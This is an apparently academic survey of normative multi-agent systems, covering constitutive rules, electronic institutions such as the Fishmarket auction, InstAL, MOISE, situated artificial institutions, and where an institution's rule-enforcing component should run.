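Several philosophers deny that constitutive rules are a special kind of rule. In 1957 the legal philosopher Alf Ross imagined a tribe who believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. Ross argued that the word adds nothing, because one can just say that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo purification. He thought legal terms such as "ownership" work the same way.

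Hindriks argues in the other direction, that adding a status term can turn a regulative rule into a constitutive one. *In defence of constitutive rules* (Roversi, 2021) describes an example that Hindriks developed with Francesco Guala. The original rule gives the first person to occupy a piece of land the right to its exclusive use. If such land is called that person's "property", the rule splits into two: first occupation makes land property, and property gives a right to exclusive use. The new version has a constitutive rule, but everyone has the same rights as before.

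Morin, in *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, argues that all rules are constitutive in a trivial sense. Without the rule about driving on the right, nobody could commit the offence of driving on the left. He also argues that Searle's formula, "X counts as Y", does not separate constitutive rules from regulative ones. He rewrites the driving rule as "not driving on the right counts as an infraction", and the rule for a chess knight as an instruction about how to move it. In his view, most rules imply statuses, and a rule has social effects because people accept it. For example, he could decide to call a key on his keyboard Jacqueline, which would be a well-formed constitutive rule with no consequences.

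Roversi agrees that a rule's wording does not settle whether it is constitutive. For instance, "broken bottles count as weapons in pub brawls" looks constitutive but serves to extend a ban. The difference, he says, lies in how people use a rule. He defends the distinction with the example of a student who fails an exam and asks for a week or more of private help. When the professor replies that he has already done his formal duty, the student retorts, "But you are a professor!" Roversi argues that the student is appealing to the point of being a professor, and could not do so if the word were only shorthand for a list of duties.

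This is a plausible account of how people understand institutions, but a monitoring program applies only the rules it has. For software, the better defence of constitutive rules is practical. Boella and van der Torre accept that regulative rules can replace them, but compare a status term to an abstract data type in programming, whose internal details a programmer can change without rewriting the code that uses it. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, likewise treats counts-as rules as a practical way to keep norms concise.

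Suppose a marketplace accepts five methods of payment, and eight of its norms depend on whether the buyer has paid. Without the term "payment", it needs a separate rule for each pairing of method and norm, 40 in all. With the term, it needs five constitutive rules and eight norms, or 13 rules in total. Adding a sixth method would require eight more rules without the term, but only one with it. The term isn't worth adding for a single method and a single norm, because it would turn one rule into two. Boella and van der Torre therefore advise designers to consider how many norms share the same conditions and how often those conditions change.

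The objections also do not undermine the distinction between permission and power. A designer could delete the word "sale" and state directly which signatures oblige an owner to hand over goods. The broker's signature at 90 would still create that obligation, and the dismissed broker's would not.

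## Electronic institutions as running software

An electronic institution is a program in which agents meet, exchange messages under fixed rules and produce results that count officially, such as a sale. Pablo Noriega modelled the idea on Spanish fish auctions in a 1997 dissertation, and Carles Sierra, Marc Esteva and others developed it into a general method with its own tools. Owen Cliffe, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget instead wrote institutions as logical rules about events. Organisational models such as MOISE start from roles, groups and shared goals.

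### What the designer specifies

In *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, Artikis and Pitt list five parts of an electronic institution: a shared language, roles, scenes, a structure that links the scenes, and norms. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, gives the fullest account, with a fish market as its example.

The shared language covers the things agents can talk about, such as boxes of fish and prices, and the speech acts they can use, such as informing and committing. It also describes attributes (a buyer's credit), constraints (a bid may not exceed that credit) and updates (a purchase reduces it). Messages refer to roles instead of named agents, because the designer cannot know which agents will join. Some roles exclude each other. In the fish market, for example, an auctioneer may not also buy or sell.

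A scene is a conversation with one purpose, such as registering buyers or auctioning a box. The designer draws it as a graph. Each node is a point the conversation can reach, and each link is either a message or a pause of a set length. A message may have preconditions, which the software checks before accepting the message, and updates, which it applies afterwards. The designer also sets how many agents may play each role and where they can enter and leave.

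These graphs are finite state machines, which Singh criticised for leaving little room for exceptions. The fish market's designers chose them because most engineers know them and they restrict what agents say but not how they decide. d'Inverno and colleagues concede that commitments might make the same rules shorter and easier to change while the institution is running.

Transitions link the scenes. At an "or" transition an agent chooses where to go next, and at an "and" transition agents wait for one another. The fish market closes through an "and" transition, so the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators who register buyers and sellers must all arrive before any of them can leave.

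Norms connect what an agent says in one scene with what it must say in another. A strict norm has the form "if agents have sent these messages and these conditions hold, then those messages must follow". For example, if the auctioneer announces in the auction that a box is sold for 50, the buyer must pay 50 in the settlement scene. The fish market gets a similar effect without explicit norms. A sale should add the box to the buyer's list of purchases, and only buyers whose list is empty can leave the market.

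### ISLANDER and AMELI

ISLANDER is a graphical editor in which the designer draws the scenes and their links. It saves the design as a file that a second program, AMELI, can run. AMELI uses its own software agents to do this. An institution manager admits participants and keeps track of the whole institution, and each scene and transition also has a manager.

Every participant also has a governor, which handles all its dealings with the institution. Participants cannot send one another messages directly. Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues explain in *Modeling Agent Institutions* that a governor admits a message only if it complies with the rules in the current state. An admitted message changes the official record, and any other message has no effect. This filtering is a form of regimentation. Since participants deal only with their governors, their owners can build them however they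 like. Another tool, aBUILDER, generates a skeleton agent that can navigate the scenes, so the developer only has to program its decisions.

### One buyer in the Fishmarket

The fish market sells by Dutch auction, with a falling price, and its auction scene has seven links.

| Point in the conversation | What happens | Next point |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The auctioneer offers a box at the starting price | Bidding |
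| Bidding | Nobody bids for 200 milliseconds | Price call |
| Price call | The auctioneer offers the box at a lower price, still above the reserve | Bidding |
| Price call | The auctioneer withdraws the box | End |
| Bidding | A buyer without enough credit bids | Bidding |
| Bidding | A buyer with enough credit bids | Declaration |
| Declaration | The auctioneer declares the sale | End |

Suppose a restaurant sends an agent with 100 in credit. The cod starts at 60, the reserve is 40, the price falls in steps of 5 and the auctioneer's fee is 10 per cent.

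1. The institution manager admits the agent and connects it to a governor. The agent is only a guest until the institution has checked its credentials for the role of buyer.
2. The agent registers in the buyers' registry and asks to move to the auction. It can enter only at the start, and only if there are fewer than 100 buyers.
3. The auctioneer offers the cod at 60, then 55, then 50. The agent bids 50, and its governor accepts the bid because bidding is open and the agent has enough credit.
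4. The auctioneer declares the sale. AMELI reduces the agent's credit to 50 and adds a fee of 5 to the auctioneer's takings.
5. The agent has made a purchase, so it cannot go straight to the exit. It goes to the settlement scene, where it collects the invoice and the fish, and then leaves.

The buyer cannot break a duty to pay, because the institution takes the money as soon as the auctioneer declares the sale. This works only if the buyer's credit represents money that the market can collect.

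If the agent had only 45 in credit, its bid of 50 would have failed. The scene above discards such a bid, but under the market's full rules, the auctioneer restarts the round at a higher price, and the bidder cannot return until the accounting office has restored its credit. The auctioneer also restarts the round when two bids are made at the same price.

### What a check of the design can miss

ISLANDER checks a design before anyone runs it. It looks for undefined roles and terms, unreachable points in a conversation, and roles that can enter a scene but not leave it. It also checks that an agent that takes on a duty can reach the scene where it falls due.

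The published auction contains errors that show the limits of such checks. A search for undefined roles would find that its messages refer to a "bidder", although the institution defines only a "buyer". But the declaration of a sale requires a price at or below the reserve, a condition that evidently belongs to the withdrawal of an unsold box. The auctioneer may offer a box only above the reserve, so no sale could go through. A check of the graph alone would miss this, because the graph links the declaration to the end. The declaration also fails to add the box to the buyer's purchases, so even if a sale went through, the buyer could leave without settling.

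d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to prove that a design has every property their model requires, because programmers must build each check into ISLANDER separately. They also leave aside what happens when one agent acts in several scenes at once. Suppose a market ran two auctions in parallel, and a buyer with a credit of 100 bid 80 in both. Each bid could pass the credit check before either sale reduced the credit, and the buyer would then owe 160.

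Checking whether norms are consistent is harder still. According to Artikis and Pitt, ISLANDER's check covers only strict norms and requires the designer to list every possible value in advance. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the check may be impractical for large systems.

### Rules about events

Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2007), in *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions*, argue that institutions will be really useful only when designers can prove what does or does not hold in every possible encounter. Their model has no scenes. An institution consists of events, facts that events can start or end, an initial state and two relations:

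- The generation relation *G* takes an event and a condition on the current state, and gives the institutional events that follow. It expresses rules of the "counts as" kind.
- The consequence relation *C* also takes an event and a condition, and gives the facts that start and the facts that end.

The facts include powers, permissions and obligations. When something happens in the world, the program first applies *G* repeatedly to find all the institutional events that follow, except those that nobody had the power to bring about. It then adds a violation for each event that was not permitted and each obligation whose deadline has passed. Finally, it applies *C* to all these events to obtain the next state. As in the event calculus, a fact holds until an event ends it.

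Designers write the rules in a language called InstAL. *Legal Modelling and Reasoning using Institutions* (De Vos, Padget and Satoh, 2011) uses it to model part of Japanese contract law. Under one rule, a sale in the world generates a legal sale if the seller has the goods and the buyer has the money. An obligation specifies an act, a deadline and the violation that occurs if the deadline passes before the act is done.

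In their test case, a buyer has paid for a piece of jewellery that the seller has not handed over. The table leaves out the starting event and the payment deadline, which the buyer meets.

| Event in the world | Main institutional event | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The parties agree on a sale | Legal sale | The buyer must pay and the seller must hand over the jewellery |
| The buyer pays | Legal payment | Only the seller's duty remains |
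| The deadline for handing over passes | Violation by the seller | The buyer has the power to cancel |
| The seller receives a reminder | None | The seller must hand over the jewellery by a second deadline |
| The second deadline passes | Violation by the seller | The buyer still has the power to cancel |
| The buyer cancels | Legal cancellation | The seller must repay the buyer |
| The seller repays | Legal repayment | The buyer has the money back |

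The program concludes that the cancellation is valid. The third row, however, shows a mistake in the model. Under the article of the civil code that it represents, a party may cancel for late performance only after demanding performance and allowing a reasonable period. In the model, the buyer can cancel as soon as the first deadline passes, without sending a reminder. The test case does not expose the mistake because this buyer did send a reminder.

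A designer could find such a loophole by asking whether any sequence of events lets a buyer cancel without a reminder. To answer questions like this, the tools translate InstAL into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the programmer describes what a solution must satisfy and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy it. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) reports that a complete list of events has exactly one solution, which the solver finds in time proportional to the length of the list. If the solver has to fill in missing events, the problem is NP-complete. The contract model has 12 kinds of event in the world, so even ignoring who performs them, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, sequences of ten events. A solver doesn't have to try them one by one, but a search can still become too slow, and it covers only sequences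 up to the length the designer has chosen.

InstAL did not help designers ask such questions, so Hopton, Cliffe and colleagues (2010) added a query language in *InstQL*. Corapi and colleagues automated part of the repair. The designer supplies a test case with the expected outcome, and a learning program proposes the smallest set of rule changes that produces that outcome. In the contract model, one extra condition could close the loophole by granting the power to cancel only when the second deadline passes. The designer still has to judge each proposal, because rules that pass the test cases may be wrong in other cases.

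### Organisations with roles, groups and goals

A MOISE specification has three parts. The structural part defines roles and groups, including how many agents each role needs. The functional part breaks a shared goal into smaller ones and bundles these into missions. The normative part states which roles must or may take on which missions. For example, a fish wholesaler might have a dispatch group with one checker and up to five packers. Somebody must pack an order before the checker can inspect it, and a norm obliges the checker to take on the inspection mission.

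In the JaCaMo platform, some shared artifacts hold the state of a MOISE organisation. Once the packers report that an order is packed, one of these artifacts creates an obligation for the checker to inspect the order. The checker's program determines whether the checker complies.

d'Inverno and colleagues compare an earlier implementation of MOISE's organisational artifacts with their own system. It lets agents talk directly to one another instead of through governors, and it supports both norms that agents can break and norms that they cannot. However, they judge that it can express only the equivalent of a single scene. MOISE represents goals explicitly, which electronic institutions do not. That makes it a natural choice for a team with a common task, but less so for a buyer and a seller who share little beyond the transaction.

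### How the approaches differ

| | Electronic institutions | InstAL | MOISE in JaCaMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can agents break the rules? | Not the rules built into scenes, but optional norms can allow it | Yes, and the program records a violation | Some of them |
| Can the designer verify the rules beforehand? | The structure of scenes, and some norms | Any property the solver can search for, within a chosen length | Mainly whether the specification is well formed |
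| Does the institution see anything besides messages? | No | Any event that somebody reports to it | Yes, what agents do with artifacts |
| Is there a central component? | Yes, AMELI | It needs one agreed order of events | Shared artifacts, though agents can also talk directly |

Artikis and Pitt also object that blocking may discourage agents from joining and that the blocking software may itself fail. Defenders reply that auctions need strict enforcement because cheating there can be costly. A later version of the tools is closer to the critics' position, since it can check each message against a separate list of norms, some of which agents can break, and apply a correction when they do.

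The restriction to messages is harder to remove. An electronic institution records that a seller has delivered fish because an authorised agent said so, and the designer has to find another way to ensure that the statement is true. Fornara and colleagues compare this with ANTE, a system for electronic contracts in which agents deal with one another freely and trusted third parties report payments and deliveries. ANTE does not formally check a contract's rules in advance. MANET, which they also compare, places institutions inside the agents' environment.

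InstAL can accept a delivery scan as easily as a message, but its solver processes events one at a time. If a payment and a cancellation cross, as in the bookseller's case, a buyer and a seller who each run a copy of the program may enter the two events in different orders and reach different results.

### Working tools and prototypes

Researchers used ISLANDER and AMELI to build many electronic institutions. d'Inverno and colleagues mention auctions, electronic markets, public policy and online games among the uses for which they or others had built systems. Researchers also designed one called Carrel for allocating organs for transplant. Building such a system is a much smaller achievement than running a market, though, and their list gives no numbers of traders or sales.

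Other parts of this work were less advanced when their developers described them. The version of electronic institutions without a central operator was an unfinished prototype. The contract model in InstAL could be queried offline, but its developers were still working on a way for running agents to consult it. An early program for Fornara and Colombetti's artificial institutions simulated an English auction and slowed down badly as the number of participants grew. Fornara and Colombetti then began to rewrite their model with standard web technologies, partly because few software engineers knew the logic used in the earlier version.

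## Situated institutions: tying norms to events in the environment

Suppose an auction has a norm that the winner must pay. People in the auction raise their hands or press keys, and a bank moves money between accounts. A program can apply the norm only if something connects these events to the words "winner" and "pay". In an electronic institution, participants make this connection themselves by sending messages. A situated institution instead takes at least some of its facts from the environment.

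Researchers use the word "situated" in three senses:

- In a Situated Artificial Institution (SAI), the model of de Brito and colleagues, rules tie each term in a norm to agents, events or states in the environment.
- Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Formal Specification of Artificial Institutions Using the Event Calculus*, describe institutions in the abstract, using a model called OCeAN. Tampitsikas, Bromuri and Schumacher, in *MANET*, put institutions in spaces inside the agents' software environment, which agents can enter and leave.
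- Campos, López-Sánchez and colleagues, in *Formalising Situatedness and Adaptation in Electronic Institutions*, lay an electronic institution over a system that already exists, such as road traffic. They call the result a situated electronic institution.

### How things acquire a status

SAI divides the environment into agents, events and properties that describe its current state. It records each event with the agent that caused it, or with no agent if the event came from the environment itself, such as the tick of a clock.

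The institution can give any of these elements a status function, Searle's term for an official standing and the role that goes with it. An agent may have the status of auctioneer, and an utterance the status of bid. The fact that more than 20 people are in a room at 10 a.m. on Friday may have the status of a quorum. Each status function applies to only one kind of element, so a program can detect badly formed norms. The addressee of a norm must be an agent status, and whatever fulfils the norm must be an event or a state status, so the program would reject a norm that obliges "evacuation" to bring about "firefighter".

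A constitutive rule in SAI is a tuple ⟨*x*, *y*, *t*, *m*⟩, which means that *x* counts as *y* when the event *t* has happened and while the condition *m* holds. The designer can leave out *t* or *m*. How long the status lasts depends on what has it:

- An agent keeps its status from the event *t* for as long as *m* holds and the agent remains in the system.
- A state keeps its status from *t* for as long as both *m* and the state itself hold.
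- An event has its status only at the instant it occurs.

Rules can form chains, because *x* may itself be a status. For example, if bidders count as auction participants, someone who stops being a bidder also stops being a participant. A rule can also leave *x* empty, which creates a status that is not attached to anything in the environment. A district might, for instance, count as electrically risky once a firefighter has raised an alert.

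### From a raised hand to a payment

An auction house could use the following rules, which are invented for illustration.

| *x* | Counts as *y* | When *t* | While *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | Bidder | It checks in at the desk | It has not checked out |
| A raised hand | Bid | – | Bidding is open, and whoever raised the hand is a bidder |
| A number typed on a handset | Bid | – | Bidding is open, and whoever typed it is a bidder |
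| An agent | Winner | The hammer falls | It is a bidder, and the sales record lists it as the highest |
| A bank transfer | Payment | – | The sender is the winner, and the amount is the price |

The norm obliges the winner to pay. Suppose Ann buys a lot for 50.

| What happens | What it counts as | What Ann must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ann checks in | Ann is a bidder | Nothing |
| A waiter raises a hand | Nothing, because the waiter is not a bidder | Nothing |
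| Ann raises her hand at 50 | A bid | Nothing |
| The hammer falls, and the record lists Ann | Ann is the winner | Pay 50 |
| Ann transfers 50 | A payment | Nothing more |

The conditions must be chosen carefully because a bid has its status only for an instant, so something in the environment has to preserve the highest bid until the hammer falls. Here the sales record does this. If the fourth rule instead required the screen in the room to show Ann's number, she would stop being the winner, and owe nothing, as soon as the screen changed to the next lot.

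SAI also cannot combine several events into one, so two transfers of 25 would not count as a payment of 50. A designer who wants to allow instalments can use a state, such as a balance of zero, instead of the event.

### Whose duty it is, and whose act counts

A norm in SAI applies to a status, such as "firefighter", but the monitor must check what particular agents do. So when de Brito and colleagues connected the six-part norm tuple to their status functions, they had to decide which agents a norm binds, what happens when an agent loses the status, and whether an agent must perform all the qualifying acts or just one.

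They answer the first question by giving every agent with the status its own duty. If three agents are firefighters when a zone becomes insecure, the monitor creates three norm instances, each recording one agent and the status it had at the time.

One qualifying act is enough, but the norm determines who can perform it. If the norm requires an event, each agent must produce such an event itself. If it requires a state, everyone's duty ends when the state holds, no matter who brought it about. In the auction, Ann's norm requires an event, so a transfer by her friend Ben would not discharge her duty, even if another rule made it count as a payment. If the norm instead required the state "the price has been paid", Ben could pay for her.

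The following run of a crisis-management system shows both answers. The mayor must evacuate secure zones, and firefighters must evacuate insecure ones. The teams work at tables that detect tagged objects, here called tokens.

| Step | What happens | What it counts as | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city centre is in the preventive phase. Bob checks in at the mayor's table, and Tom, Jim and Ana at the fire brigade's | The centre is secure, Bob is mayor, and the others are firefighters | Bob must evacuate the centre |
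| 2 | Bob places a launch token on the table | An evacuation | Bob has fulfilled his duty |
| 3 | The phase changes to emergency, with 50 people in the centre | The centre is insecure | Tom, Jim and Ana must each evacuate it |
| 4 | Tom places a token, and Jim sends a message | Two evacuations | Tom and Jim have fulfilled their duties |
| 5 | The phase returns to preventive | The centre is secure | Ana has violated her duty |

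Ana is in violation although two colleagues had already evacuated the same place. A norm that required the state "the centre is evacuated" would have released her at step 4, which seems more sensible for this task. The event form suits duties that each agent must perform personally, such as paying a deposit.

Step 5 should also give Bob a new duty, since the centre is secure again and he is still mayor, but the published run doesn't show one. This may be because norm instances carry no date, so the new instance would be identical to the one Bob has already fulfilled.

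An agent that loses the status also loses the duty. If Ana had stopped being a firefighter before step 5, she would not have committed a violation. The same rule clears a violation that has already occurred, if there is still time to repair it. This is reasonable when a firefighter's shift ends, but not when someone owes a debt. Under the auction rules above, Ann could end her duty to pay by checking out after the hammer falls, because she would stop being a bidder and therefore stop being the winner.

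de Brito and colleagues acknowledge that other designs could keep the obligation alive after the status has gone. Within SAI, the auction house could base the status of winner on the sales record alone, which Ann cannot change. Even then, the status would end if Ann's agent left the system.

### A zone that nobody has to evacuate

The crisis-management case comes from *Supporting flexible regulation of crisis management by means of situated artificial institution* (de Brito, Thévin and colleagues, 2016), which gives a fuller version. A token at one point on a table refers to the city centre, and what it counts as depends on who places it. If the mayor places it, it counts as a command to evacuate the centre. If a firefighter or the logistics team places it, it counts as carrying out the evacuation, and if the support team places it, it counts as supporting the evacuation.

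Four norms divide evacuation duties between the mayor and the firefighters. The mayor must command the evacuation of secure zones and must not command that of insecure ones. Firefighters must evacuate insecure zones and must not evacuate secure ones. A zone is "secure" if it is safe enough for people who are not professional rescuers to carry out the evacuation.

The mayor and the firefighters define the word differently. Both require the crisis to be in its preventive phase. The mayor also requires the zone to have fewer than 500 inhabitants, while the firefighters require it to have no electrical risk. Their definitions can conflict in two ways during the preventive phase.

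| Inhabitants | Electrical risk? | Secure to the mayor? | Secure to the firefighters? | Who thinks they must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | No | Yes | Yes | The mayor |
| 300 | Yes | Yes | No | Both |
| 1,000 | No | No | Yes | Nobody |
| 1,000 | Yes | No | No | The firefighters |

The dangerous case is the third row, where the mayor thinks the zone needs professionals, while the firefighters think the zone is the mayor's job and that the norms forbid them to help. Each side is following the norms correctly under its own definition, so rewording the norms would not remove the disagreement.

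de Brito and colleagues replace the two definitions with one set of constitutive rules for the whole institution:

- The preventive phase counts as the zone being secure while there is no electrical risk and the zone either has at most 500 inhabitants or is already secure.
- The preventive phase counts as the zone being insecure while there is an electrical risk.
- The emergency phase always counts as the zone being insecure.

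The words "already secure" prevent responsibility from changing hands during an evacuation. If a zone has 450 inhabitants and another 100 people arrive, it stays secure and the mayor stays in charge. As a result, two zones with 550 inhabitants each can have different statuses, depending on how many people they had earlier.

The new rules resolve the second row of the table in favour of the firefighters, but as published they do not resolve the third. A zone with 1,000 inhabitants and no electrical risk is not secure, unless it was secure before, and neither of the other rules makes it insecure. None of the four norms applies, so nobody has to evacuate the zone, even though everyone now agrees on the definitions. This is probably an oversight, because the same paper elsewhere describes a zone with more than 500 inhabitants as insecure.

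The gap can be closed by adding a constitutive rule under which the preventive phase counts as the zone being insecure while the zone does not count as secure. The firefighters must then evacuate the zone, and the mayor must not command its evacuation. None of the four norms has to change, which supports the case for keeping constitutive rules separate from norms. A designer could have found the gap by checking all 16 combinations of phase, population, electrical risk and previous status, each of which has two values.

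The separation also helps when working methods change, as with the marketplace's methods of payment. If the mayor starts giving commands by message instead of by token, the designer replaces one constitutive rule.

### Institutions that agents can enter

In OCeAN, an agent performs an institutional act by declaring it in a message. The declaration takes effect only if the sender has the power to perform the act and the context is right. For example, a message that opens an auction has no effect before the starting time. Powers usually come with roles, and each role belongs to a particular entity, so the auctioneer of one auction has no power over another. So that the first roles can be assigned, Fornara and Colombetti represent the system itself as an agent that can assign any role.

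MANET gives each institution a place. An institutional space contains the participating agents along with the norms, agreements and sanctions, all of which agents can inspect. An agent can therefore read the rules before it decides whether to take part. The space handles events in three ways:

1. If an agent attempts an act inside the space, the act takes effect only if the agent has both the power and the permission to perform it.
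2. If something happens outside the space, a counts-as rule can turn it into an event inside.
3. If an agent has not met an obligation by its deadline, a sanction follows.

Tampitsikas and colleagues describe MANET as a system in which agents are free to break the rules. However, the first of these rules blocks forbidden acts inside the space, so in practice agents can violate only their obligations. Tampitsikas and colleagues also say that a designer may let an agent that has the power but not the permission to act do so and be sanctioned, which would require a different rule.

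One example is a market in which hospitals trade medicines, equipment and blood by Dutch auction. An employee of the auction house publishes an agreement that names the item, the minimum price and a deadline, and interested agents add themselves to it. At the deadline, having joined the agreement counts as taking the role of buyer in a new space created for the auction.

When one space contains another, designers must decide whose norms apply in the inner one. In MANET's first version, an event affects only the space where it happens, and a market's norms do not apply in the auctions inside it. This keeps each auction simple, but designers may want a market to forbid some of its members from bidding in any auction. Fornara and colleagues conclude that designers need a way to make certain events visible outside their space.

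Both models differ from SAI in how they treat an agent that leaves. In OCeAN, an active norm creates a commitment in the agent's own name. In one of Fornara and Colombetti's examples, a boss must pay each employee shortly after the end of the month. If the boss fails to, it must pay the salary plus 10 per cent, and the institution gains the power to lower the boss's reputation score by 2. If the boss gives up the role, the norm ends, but any commitment it has already created remains.

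The sanctions do not survive in the same way, because the published axioms apply them only if the norm is still in force when the violation occurs. A boss that resigns just after the end of the month still owes the salary, but faces neither the surcharge nor the loss of reputation if it doesn't pay. The designer could prevent this by copying the sanctions into the commitment when the norm creates it.

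In MANET, if a buyer leaves the auction while it still has a duty to pay, that event counts as grounds for a sanction of 200 credits. This stops buyers from leaving without a penalty, but a fixed sum may not deter a buyer that regrets a purchase of 1,000 credits. The market must also be able to collect the sanction after the buyer has left.

### An institution laid over existing traffic

OCeAN and MANET assume that agents come to the institution. Campos and colleagues start from a system already running, and their example is a junction of two roads. A program called a modeller follows a car through a camera and represents it inside the institution as if it were an ordinary participant. When the car enters the junction, the modeller reports this to the police agents in the car's name. In the other direction, the modeller can ask the traffic authority to take points off the driver's licence,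 and another program sets the traffic lights. All of this passes through a two-way channel called the bridge.

Unlike an ordinary electronic institution, this situated institution can't block violations such as driving through a red light, so it needs rules for responding to them. Although the institution is connected to the road, its main published norm is triggered by a police agent's report that a car did not stop, not by the car passing the light. The norm then obliges that agent to fine the car five points. A car that no police agent sees will escape the fine, and a false report has the same effect as a true one.

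A driver whose car sends its own position by satellite navigation probably knows about the institution, but a driver tracked only by a camera may not know that it exists. Not knowing does little harm with traffic lights, because drivers already know the law, but enforcing an unfamiliar rule this way would be unfair. MANET avoids the problem inside its spaces by letting agents read the norms.

### When the facts are wrong

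Both papers on SAI assume that information about the environment arrives through "reliable interfaces". If the information is wrong, the institution can apply every rule correctly and still reach a harmful result. Suppose a zone with no electrical risk has 1,000 inhabitants, but a database lists only 300. The zone then counts as secure, so the institution forbids the firefighters to evacuate it.

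Faulty data is more dangerous when no person reviews it before it creates an obligation. In a more automated version of the crisis system, de Brito and colleagues let the arrival of information about a flood count as the mayor's request for an evacuation. A faulty water gauge could then trigger an evacuation that the mayor never considered.

Missing information can be as harmful as false information. A zone counts as free of electrical risk unless a firefighter has raised an alert, so an uninspected zone is treated as safe. The designer could instead require a report that the zone is safe, but then no zone would count as secure until somebody had inspected it. Under the published rules, an alert also lasts only while the person who raised it is still a firefighter. If that person leaves the system, the zone stops counting as risky, even if the damaged cable is still live.

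According to Fornara and colleagues, OCeAN treats any unrecorded act as not done, like the norm monitor described earlier. A monitor needs some default, because if it waited for proof of non-payment, it would wait forever. But the marketplace could ask the buyer for a receipt before imposing a sanction.

Parties may also disagree about what happened. ANTE, the contract system mentioned earlier, relies on its trusted third parties to certify events. In the purchase, the bank would certify the transfer and the carrier would certify the delivery. This helps when the buyer and seller each have a reason to lie, but any error the carrier certifies also becomes an official fact.

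SAI has no procedure for disputes, though its rules could account for them. A designer can treat reports, instead of the facts, as elements of the environment. For instance, the carrier's delivery record could count as delivery only while the buyer has no open complaint. Somebody would still have to decide the complaint, and a dishonest buyer could file one to delay payment.

Agents may also fake an act and still have it count. In the crisis system, a token on a table counts as an evacuation whether or not anybody has left the zone. In the run above, Bob fulfilled his duty to evacuate the city centre even though 50 people were still there. A seller could likewise post an empty box, because the carrier's scanner reads only the label.

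Requiring better evidence makes events harder to stage. For example, the duty to evacuate could end only when the population count reaches zero, and the duty to deliver only when the buyer has opened the parcel in front of the carrier. Both checks take time and money, and the first depends on an accurate count. A marketplace might reserve inspection for expensive goods and accept the scan for the rest.

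### Working software, few measurements

The software for SAI includes an interpreter for constitutive rules and a norm monitor, and de Brito and colleagues have published the code. The software can connect to two norm engines that use different models of norms, which is good evidence that one layer of status functions can serve more than one kind of norm. Their five-step run illustrates the model but does not measure its performance. In the crisis-management project, they describe a prototype and leave quantitative analysis for later. They do not compare emergency teams with and without the system, so the claim that it improves coordination is supported only by worked examples.

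Tampitsikas and colleagues built MANET as a prototype in Prolog, a logic programming language, on the GOLEM platform. MANET has also run a marketplace for energy producers. Fornara and colleagues reported that, at the time of their comparison, OCeAN and MANET had no service for assessing performance and no way to check an institution's formal properties before running it. Campos and colleagues give definitions and the traffic example but report no experiments on situated institutions.

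None of these papers tests an institution with faulty sensors or with agents that try to deceive it. Agents in the simulated mining settlement described earlier did receive false information, but the ledger always had access to the true facts.

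## Where an institution runs and who may change its rules

An institution needs a component that records the official facts and decides whether an agent has broken a rule. Whoever runs that component gains power over the agents, because they could record a false payment, overlook a breach or rewrite the rules. Charpenay and colleagues accept that governance requires a point where decisions are made, and that this point is somewhat central even in a decentralised system. A designer can choose how central to make it and who can change its rules.

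### Four places to put an organ-allocation institution

Charpenay and colleagues compare the options using Carrel, the institution mentioned earlier that was designed to allocate organs in Spain. In their simplified version, a surgeon's request for an organ creates an agent that contacts agents at other hospitals. A hospital with a donor replies with an offer, which the requesting agent can confirm or reject only if it has a certificate from the transplant authority.

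A norm forbids a hospital from accepting an organ if it has already received an offer of a better match. For example, a hospital violates the norm if it accepts a match scored 60 out of 100 after being offered one scored 80, but not if it accepts the 60 before the 80 arrives.

When a hospital registers, the authority gains the power to revoke its certificate if it violates the norm. Revocation shuts the hospital out of later allocations, which also harms patients who had no part in the violation. The protocol requires a certificate even to reject an offer, so a hospital without one cannot decline, and the donor's hospital may wait for an answer while the organ deteriorates. Requiring the certificate only for confirmations would avoid this delay.

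If programmers build the norms into every agent, the institution needs no separate component, but changing a norm may require changing every agent. Charpenay and colleagues describe four alternatives on the Web.

| Placement | What it observes | Can it sanction? | How it changes a norm | How central it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only server | Nothing the agents do | No | It publishes a new version for agents to fetch | Least |
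| Read-write server | Each request for a certificate | Yes, by refusing the certificate | It publishes the new version and applies it to later requests | Moderately |
| Proxy | Every message | Yes, by changing a message | It applies the new version to all messages | Most |
| Accountable agent | What it asks about or other agents report | Only if other agents act on its decisions | It announces the new version | Depends on how far others rely on it |

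The read-only server is little more than a published rulebook. The read-write server issues a separate certificate for each decision, so agents have to return to it every time. It receives their decisions but not the negotiations behind them. A hospital that prefers an organ scored 60 could leave an offer of one scored 80 unanswered, and the server might never receive any record of the better offer.

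A proxy passes on all the hospitals' messages, so it would see both offers. It can add a certificate to a proper confirmation or turn an improper one into a rejection. The hospital that sent the improper confirmation finds out when the donor's hospital acknowledges a rejection that the sender never wrote. The agents need no changes to work with a proxy, but they have to trust an operator that can rewrite their messages.

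In the last design, the institution is an agent with duties of its own. A hospital that has waited too long for an organ can demand an explanation and dispute the recorded facts, and the norm may be revised as a result. However, the institution has no technical control over the hospitals' messages, so its authority depends on their cooperation.

Where an institution runs also affects its access to physical facts. A server waits for others to contact it, whereas a proxy or an accountable agent can collect information itself, for example by reading the thermometer in an organ's transport box. Several servers could share the work, but a hospital sanctioned by one might still get certificates from another until that server received notice of the sanction.

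A system is easier to decentralise later than to centralise. A proxy can redirect agents to a server while the system is running, but putting a proxy between agents that already talk directly requires re-engineering all of them. Designers who are in doubt therefore have reason to start with a proxy, although its operator may be reluctant to give up control. Charpenay and colleagues present the four designs as a research agenda and report no tests of them.

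### A controller beside each agent

A central coordinator can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Minsky and Ungureanu avoid this in *Law-Governed Interaction* by giving each agent a controller, a separate trusted program that all the agent's messages under the group's rules must pass through. Every controller applies the same rules, called the law, but decides each case using only the current event and its own agent's recorded state, which the agent cannot alter.

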